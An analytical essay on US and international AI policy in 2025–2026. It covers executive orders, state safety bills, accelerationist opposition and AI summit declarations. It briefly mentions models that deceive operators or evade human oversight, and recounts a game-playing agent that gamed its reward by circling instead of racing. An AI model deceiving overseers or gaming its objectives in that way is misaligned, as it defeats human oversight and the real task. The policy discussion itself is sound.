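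In December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge these laws and made some broadband money conditional on a state having no "onerous" AI laws. The only state law it names is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. Trump also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but proposed exempting those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. He did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, so the override would cover them too, although he had not singled them out.

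| Under Biden | Under Trump by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on the largest training runs | Ended, with no mandatory replacement |
| Voluntary government testing of frontier models | Continued under a new name |
| NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks | Continued, with orders to cut diversity, misinformation and climate change |
| Action against discrimination by AI | Ended, with new purchasing rules against diversity, equity and inclusion |
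| Labour-market studies and advice to employers | Ended, with new plans for AI skills training and labour-market studies |

Opponents had complained of left-wing ideas and government control, and most of both were removed. The Action Plan called for cutting references to diversity from NIST's guide, even though the guide was voluntary. The reporting rule had no ideological content beyond a fear of dangerous models, but it was dropped too. Voluntary testing for weapons and cyberattacks stayed, although it came from the same administration and addressed many of the same dangers. The words "extinction" and "doomer" don't appear in any of the four 2025 orders described here. The hostility therefore seems to have been toward compulsory rules and anything associated with the left, rather than toward the idea that AI models could be dangerous.

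Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks, and his examples included weapons but not loss of control. The definition in Biden's order had included models that deceive their operators. Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", so CAISI could still study deceptive models, but its mandate no longer explicitly mentioned the risk that worries AI safety advocates most.

### Trump's own model reviews

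On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that let the government examine frontier models before their public release. Developers could choose to give it access up to 30 days in advance, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding. The National Security Agency would run classified tests, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Agencies had until 1 August to design the process, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that they finished it.

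This was less new than the law firm Ropes & Gray suggests in calling it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), traces the testing process back to the Biden administration.

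Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony because he worried it would weaken America's technological edge, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. It describes the May version as broader than the final order, whereas *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical. The final order contained no licensing or mandatory approval requirements. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

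Biden's rule required companies to report the results of their own tests. Under Trump's order, the government instead asks companies to let it test their models directly, which may reveal more. But companies can refuse, and those with more to hide have more reason to do so.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government's fiercest conflict with an AI company in 2026 was over limits on military use, not safety testing. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

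In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

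This dispute probably did more to associate Anthropic with opposition to Trump than any safety rule could have. But it was about who decides how the military uses a model, and a government could insist on unrestricted military use and still strictly regulate frontier training. The dispute also didn't noticeably turn Republican voters against the company, whose reputation was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats in the 2026 Axios Harris poll.

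### Washington's response to the September warnings

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all called for slower AI development. Their companies had been racing each other, so neither political party could easily attribute the warnings to the other. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the parties still responded differently.

While visiting Ireland, Trump blamed "a lot of negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." His allies in venture capital suspected an attempt at regulatory capture. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down. That is a fair test of sincerity for a company acting alone, but it doesn't address the companies' main difficulty, which is that whoever slows down first loses ground to everyone who doesn't. A private agreement to slow down together might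 also break competition law.

House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. But he said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories to meet as soon as possible. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, went further, saying that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that development must slow down until government could catch up.

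Democrats agreed that AI safety was urgent but disagreed on what to do about it. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called a meeting on how to respond, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to compel testimony, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI submit its models to federal safety reviews. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar proposed a narrower plan on testing and reporting.

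Basu concluded that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whichever party won Congress, partly because Trump could veto a bill. That forecast may have been too confident, because by November Trump was talking about joint guardrails with China. Federal agencies could also act without a new law. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, the AI Action Plan had ordered a review of the commission's investigations in case they burdened AI innovation.

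### Would any Biden policy have gone?

Trump meant to repeal Biden's 2023 AI order in particular. He had been attacking it for more than a year, and his party had named it in its platform. His mass revocation of Biden's orders gives some support to another explanation, that he would have cancelled anything Biden had signed. But his first-day list included only 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or about four in ten, along with 11 memoranda. The rate for contested domestic policy was surely higher, since many of the surviving orders were routine. Even so, Trump left Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centers off the list and revoked it only six months later.

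The other explanation is that AI safety advocates tied their cause to a Democratic administration. Biden's order combined frontier safety with racial equity and collective bargaining, which gave Republicans a reason to call the whole package left-wing. But the administration chose that combination, and the order's text is not evidence that the advocates wanted it. The provisions on discrimination are closer to the concerns of AI ethics critics, who often disagreed with the safety advocates. The advocates can fairly be said to have accepted the use of an executive order, which required no Republican votes and so gave no Republican in Congress a stake in defending it. A law would have lasted longer, but Congress had not passed one.

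In May and June 2026, Trump's own officials proposed that the government review frontier models for national security. The proposal had no equity provisions, and there was no Democratic president to take credit for it. Technology leaders reportedly still lobbied Trump to stop, he postponed the signing, and the result was voluntary. This is the best available test of whether the mandatory reporting rule would have survived without the rest of Biden's order, and it suggests that the rule would probably have ended under Trump even if Biden had issued it separately. Without the equity provisions, however, Republicans would have had less reason to call the order leftwing, and the AI Safety Institute might have kept its name.

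## Who organized against AI safety, and did advocacy provoke them?

The technology leaders who reportedly lobbied Trump over model reviews in May 2026 were part of an opposition that had been forming for four years. Whether safety advocates provoked that opposition depends partly on what "provoke" means, and research on older movements can help answer the question.

### When countermovements form

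In a 1996 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg described three conditions for a countermovement: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten established interests, and its opponents can find political allies. Where several institutions share power, a side that loses in one can continue the fight in another.

The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, fits this account well. Congress approved it in March 1972, and 30 of the 38 states it needed had ratified it by the end of 1973. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, founded STOP ERA in 1972, when the amendment looked likely to pass. She argued that it would take legal protections away from housewives and expose their daughters to the draft, and she found allies in state legislatures. Only five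 more states ratified the amendment before the deadline expired in 1982.

Abortion is a less clear case of backlash. Catholic groups had been fighting changes to state abortion laws since the 1960s, and voters in Michigan and North Dakota rejected legalization two months before *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that legalized abortion nationwide in January 1973. People often describe the anti-abortion movement as a backlash against *Roe*, but it predates the ruling, which gave it many more members and a national target.

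None of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions for a countermovement concerns how a movement talks. If they are right, winning a costly law should provoke a countermovement even if the advocates are courteous, and rudeness without any wins should not. Advocates could avoid a reaction to their conduct, but they can't avoid a reaction to their success without giving up their aims.

### From a joke on Twitter to a manifesto

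Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was the first organized opposition to AI safety. A physicist using the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the post, which described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". E/acc's name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Effective altruist donors funded much of the early work on AI safety.

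The founders explained their motives in an online conversation early the next year, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Jezos said they had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and "hall monitors" who want to control other people's lives. His co-founder, known as bayeslord, had more political concerns, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 writing about technologies so destructive that only worldwide surveillance might contain them. Bostrom's argument was more conditional, but bayeslord took it as a recommendation. He found it unsettling that Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, was gaining political influence at the same time.

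From the start, e/acc was partly a reaction to the AI safety movement's money and connections. It began ten months before the pause letter.

The e/acc movement also had ideas of its own. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that markets adapt to new technology better than regulators, who work from crude models of a system too complex to predict. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. By analogy, a civilization that lets companies try many things should improve faster than one that makes them all behave alike. The analogy's weakness is that selection only works if the population survives its members' failures. Many start-ups can fail without much harm to anyone else, but safety advocates fear an AI experiment whose failure would kill everyone.

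Marc Andreessen, who joined the same conversation, based little of his argument on AI. He said stagnation had been society's main problem since the 1970s, and that politics turns bitter when the economy doesn't grow.

In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and demands for regulation had got to the point where he "couldn't just let that continue" (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). This is unusually direct evidence of backlash, because an opponent said he acted in response to the advocates' progress.

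Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on 16 October 2023. It describes a campaign of "demoralization" against technology under 12 names, the first of which is "existential risk". But he thinks the campaign has lasted six decades, and his bitterest example is the defeat of nuclear power. AI safety advocates can't have provoked a grievance that goes back to the 1960s. He also says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

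The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with Jezos and bayeslord. Another investor, Joe Lonsdale, took up their cause, e/acc, which he describes as a "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. Both investors later backed the opposition's main political fund.

### The fellows and the boardroom

Three days before the manifesto appeared, Politico published an investigation of the advocates' influence, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Bordelon reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon was concerned that the network pushed fears of an AI apocalypse ahead of other problems and might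 benefit AI companies with ties to it. Lazzaro (2023) described the network's influence as covert.

These complaints were close to those of AI ethics critics, but conservatives could use them too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy to the Horizon Institute, the nonprofit that placed the fellows. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative Bull Moose Project, claims that the "donor class" behind AI safety has given $611 million to political causes, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. That total includes donations by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who is better known as an AI optimist, so it greatly overstates political giving by AI safety donors. But the group also puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. If that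 is roughly right, Republicans had a reason for suspicion that advocates could not have removed by changing their tone.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after employees and investors revolted. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the affair to Bankman-Fried's collapse a year earlier. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, called Altman's return a resounding victory for effective accelerationists, although its author disliked them.

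OpenAI's directors never gave AI safety as their reason for firing Altman. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* adds that their charter gave them a duty to humanity instead of to investors, so a board with no effective altruists might also have had grounds to act against him. The firing clearly hurt safety advocates' reputation in Silicon Valley, but it is hard to name a later opponent who joined the opposition because of it.

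### California's SB 1047

The first big fight over a bill was in California, mostly among Democrats. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, nearly the same thresholds ARI chose for its 2026 blueprint.

The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report incidents. They would also have needed to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that rented out computing power for training would have had duties as well. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and attacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and the state attorney general could have sued developers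 who broke the rules.

Wiener argued that governments usually wait for a technology to do harm and then lament it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported him, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, and so did Elon Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, called AI safety rules critical but said this bill would stifle innovation and endanger California's position as the industry's global hub.

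Bustamante reports that the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August Wiener weakened it on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed new state agency and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate passed the amended version by 30 to 9. Since opposition in the Senate grew from one member to nine while the bill got milder, a summer of lobbying and publicity explains the growth better than the bill's severity does.

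Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

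Newsom's objection conflicts with investors' most familiar one, that the bill would hurt start-ups. A law that met his objection would have to cover smaller developers, which the investors feared.

### A campaign fund, and some subpoenas

In July 2025 the opponents lost the Senate vote on state AI laws by 99 to 1. Eight weeks later their main political fund, Leading the Future, launched with $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among its backers. The fund opposed tougher AI laws and the politicians behind them, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

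Federal filings showed $50.8 million raised by the end of the year, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The announced sum presumably included pledges.

In November 2025 the fund chose Alex Bores as its first target. The New York legislature had passed his AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June, and he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Attacking him was also a warning to legislators in other states who might sponsor similar bills. Bores lost his primary in 2026.

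In a separate dispute, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits during its 2025 lawsuit with Musk. The nonprofits had criticized its plan to become a more conventional company. One was Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a newer California safety bill, SB 53. OpenAI replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. That is a plausible reason to ask about money from Musk, but it does little to justify demanding messages about a state bill.

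### Sacks against Anthropic

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it he compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He says he is "deeply afraid" and complains that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. Leading the Future was already seven weeks old, so Clark was himself reacting to opponents.

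The policies he asked for were much milder than his imagery. He wanted companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies to share data about jobs, mental health and model misbehaviour.

David Sacks responded to Clark's speech the next day. He accused Anthropic of having "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The speech prompted the attack, but Sacks's frustration had already been building for months (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

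Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He points out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He says harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. He would prefer one federal standard but thinks AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also praises Vice President JD Vance and lists Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement.

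The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is weak. Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be softened and then gave it only lukewarm support, and most state AI bills concern deepfakes, discrimination or children. Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), but support from such a prominent Democratic donor probably reassured few Republicans.

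### Regulatory capture

The opponents' best-known argument is the capture argument, which Andreessen put in its usual form in 2023. He compared AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s (Fortune, 2023). "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining the country, while "bootleggers" supported it because they would get rich selling illegal liquor. Andreessen says the bootleggers win and get a cartel, while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

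A safety law can help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors. If complying costs $10 million a year regardless of a company's size, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million. The large company might gladly pay that to be rid of its small competitor. In May 2023 Altman had asked the Senate to license the most powerful models, so it was reasonable at the time to suspect this motive.

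Advocates answer that their laws exempt small companies. SB 53's threshold is $500 million in revenue, so the same $10 million would be at most 2 percent of a covered company's revenue. Opponents can reply that legislatures may lower thresholds later, and that a company subject to the law helped write it.

The companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future. If safety laws protected big AI companies from competition, those companies should have wanted them. Anthropic is the main exception. Albergotti (2025) judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. That is probably right, but it doesn't refute Andreessen, whose theory requires sincere believers (the "Baptists").

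### The rest of the opponents' case

Opponents also call the dangers speculative. Andreessen says AI is a machine with no goals, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. According to Albergotti, Sacks thinks the predictions of doom have failed and AI is improving gradually in a healthy, competitive market. On this view, restricting real products because of imagined disasters would do more harm than good.

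Clark answers that a system can pursue the wrong goal without being alive. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote about an AI agent that was learning to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles and kept setting itself on fire, because that earned more points. He thinks language models have the same basic problem and have begun to help build their successors. The charge that AI risk is speculative is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI agents now break into computer systems, though human extinction is still a forecast.

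The objection about open models is stronger. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run or modify it. Start-ups and researchers depend on such models because they are cheap and no supplier can take them away. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. SB 1047 required a shutdown switch only for models the developer controlled, but developers still feared liability for what others did with their models.

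Amodei has denied that he wants to ban open models. Capital Brief reports that he wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that he doubts broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But a test that required safeguards users can't remove would have much the same effect as a ban, because no open model could pass it.

Andreessen also warned in June 2023 that China would gain the lead in AI, as summarized in Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers', Warns the Bigger Danger is China Gaining AI Dominance*. Amodei replies that selling American chips to China helps China far more than a state law covering a few large companies hurts the United States. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Chinese laboratories compete with his. Even so, a publication requirement is very unlikely to make America lose its lead,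 though a long halt to frontier training could, unless China stopped too.

The main moral argument for accelerationism is that delaying AI lets people die. Andreessen writes that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and that allowing those deaths by slowing it down is "a form of murder". Whether a delay loses lives overall also depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a one-year delay leads to a million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay still saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. If AI could have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths in a year, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points.

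Those are low thresholds for anyone who takes extinction seriously. Accelerationists can answer that the risk is close to zero, or that regulation wouldn't reduce it, in which case any delay only does harm. The disagreement is mostly about facts, though few of the people using the words "murder" or "extinction" treat it that way. Reporting rules like those in SB 53 would also delay AI by much less than a year.

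### Which steps were backlash?

The table sets each step against what the advocates had recently done.

| Date | What opponents or critics did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Jezos launched e/acc | Effective altruists had gained money and political influence |
| June 2023 | Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" | The pause letter and the extinction statement had drawn worldwide attention |
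| October 2023 | Politico investigated the AI fellows | Donors had placed the fellows across Washington |
| October 2023 | Andreessen published his manifesto | Leading AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House |
| November 2023 | Commentators blamed effective altruism for OpenAI's crisis | No policy success, but the board had dismissed Altman |
| Summer 2024 | Companies and investors fought SB 1047 | The California Senate had passed it by 32 to 1 |
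| August 2025 | Donors launched Leading the Future | The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to let states keep regulating AI |
| August to October 2025 | Encode received a subpoena and made it public | Encode had backed Musk in court and was campaigning for SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Sacks attacked Anthropic | California had enacted SB 53, and Clark had published his speech |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future targeted Bores | New York's legislature had passed his bill |

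The timing of the opponents' steps is weak evidence that advocacy provoked them. Nearly every step followed an advocacy success, but from 2023 on the advocates achieved something every few months, so almost any date would have a success shortly before it. There is evidence beyond timing for Andreessen's June 2023 essay, which he explained himself, and for Leading the Future. The fund's backers turned to elections just after losing badly in the Senate, a change of venue that Meyer and Staggenborg would predict. The fund's choice of Bores as a target also ties it to a particular success.

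The campaign against SB 1047 looks like ordinary lobbying. Companies fought a bill that would have cost them money, and they won amendments and then a veto. OpenAI's subpoenas came out of a lawsuit over its structure. The manifesto is mostly older ideology with AI safety added at the top.

Some of the donors had also funded a similar campaign over cryptocurrency, which nobody expects to cause human extinction. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest funders of Fairshake, a super PAC that spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections to get friendlier crypto rules. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods. Andreessen Horowitz would very likely have fought costly AI rules even if supporters of those rules had never mentioned extinction.

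SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and many of the same supporters, who were no less worried about AI the second time. SB 53 required much less of companies, drew much less opposition and became law. The comparison is imperfect because a year had passed and Newsom had taken expert advice in the meantime, but it suggests that what a bill requires of companies matters more to opponents than the advocates' fears do.

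The advocates' conduct mainly affected whom their opponents attacked and how angrily. Clark's speech gave Sacks an occasion to attack, Moskovitz's donations made the cause look Democratic, and the founders of e/acc found effective altruists insufferable before most Americans had heard of effective altruism. But there is no known example of someone with neither money in AI nor an older dislike of regulation who accepted mild safety rules and then turned against them because of how the advocates behaved. Newsom comes closest, but he signed Wiener's next bill a year after his veto.

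## Why did governments move away from safety at international AI summits?

Britain hosted the first international AI summit in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. None of the next three hosts put "safety" in the title, and the declaration from the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, doesn't contain the word. Safety partly returned later that year. Governments moved away from it mostly because of the hosts' own economic aims and much less because of advocates' warnings, although those warnings gave the US vice president, J.D. Vance, something to speak against.

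### What the four texts contain

The table draws on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

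| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Possible "catastrophic" harm | Joint research on risks, and national policies to match |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Weapons, and models that evade human oversight | A network of safety institutes, and company safety frameworks |
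| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the US or UK | None mentioned | A platform for public-interest AI, and studies of energy and jobs |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China | None mentioned | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools, research and skills |

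In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they named problems of control, in which a model does not do what people intend. But they also covered bias, privacy and help for developing countries, and said governments should consider the value of "pro-innovation" regulation. Most of the other topics that later hosts wanted to discuss were already in the declaration.

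The signers of the Bletchley Declaration promised little beyond research, policies that could differ by country, and another meeting. The next day, a smaller group went further by backing cooperation on testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had signed the declaration but was not in the group. UK Parliament records also list the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute and a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the summit's results.

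In Seoul, leaders signed a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Innovation and inclusion had joined safety in the title within six months, while Joe Biden was still president. Still, Seoul was probably the high point for specific safety commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that governments agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

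The word "safe" appears once in the Paris statement's six priorities, as the fifth of seven adjectives describing what AI should be. A short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the only risk it mentions is to "information integrity", which usually means misinformation. Most of the new work concerned access to AI, energy and employment.

In New Delhi, governments endorsed seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, scientific research and economic growth. Their declaration does not mention "risk" either. The closest passage, on secure and trusted AI, states that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and favours "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Companies separately pledged, among other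 things, to share data on how AI use affects jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

### Two refusals in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and dismissed the phrase as the title of an earlier conference. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* also quotes him saying "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. He also made the regulatory capture argument, telling governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules.

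The speech delighted supporters of light regulation. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a forceful rejection of European-style regulation.

The United States then refused to sign the summit statement, as Deseret News (2025) noted, citing Reuters. Vance's speech is the best available guide to why. The statement didn't mention catastrophic risk, so that can't have been the reason. It called for gender equality, sustainable AI and less market concentration, and the only risk named in its safety paragraph was misinformation, on which it promised more work. Vance had called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" in his speech, and his administration regarded concern about misinformation as a pretext for censorship.

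A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable" and leaves safeguards largely to industry. The Trump administration's objection in Paris therefore looks much like its objection to Biden's executive order, which was mostly about compulsory rules and anything associated with the left.

Britain also refused to sign the statement in Paris. The government said it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, and a spokesperson added that it did too little to address the challenge AI poses to national security. Taken at face value, Britain wanted the statement to say more about danger, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint about too much regulation. Computing took the refusal as a hint that Britain would follow America toward unfettered innovation. Britain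 may well also have wanted to stay on good terms with the new American president, but no minister said so.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

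As part of its new work, the institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the team, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The institute also formed a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized this turn toward defence on the grounds that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

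The AI Security Institute gave up its work on bias and free speech but kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so Computing went too far in reporting that it would also drop its focus on "the risks of AI". In its statement of 24 February, the government cited Bengio's report and warned of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Sims reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth had reason to play down the change, but his account is supported by the institute's 2026 description of its mission, which was still to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

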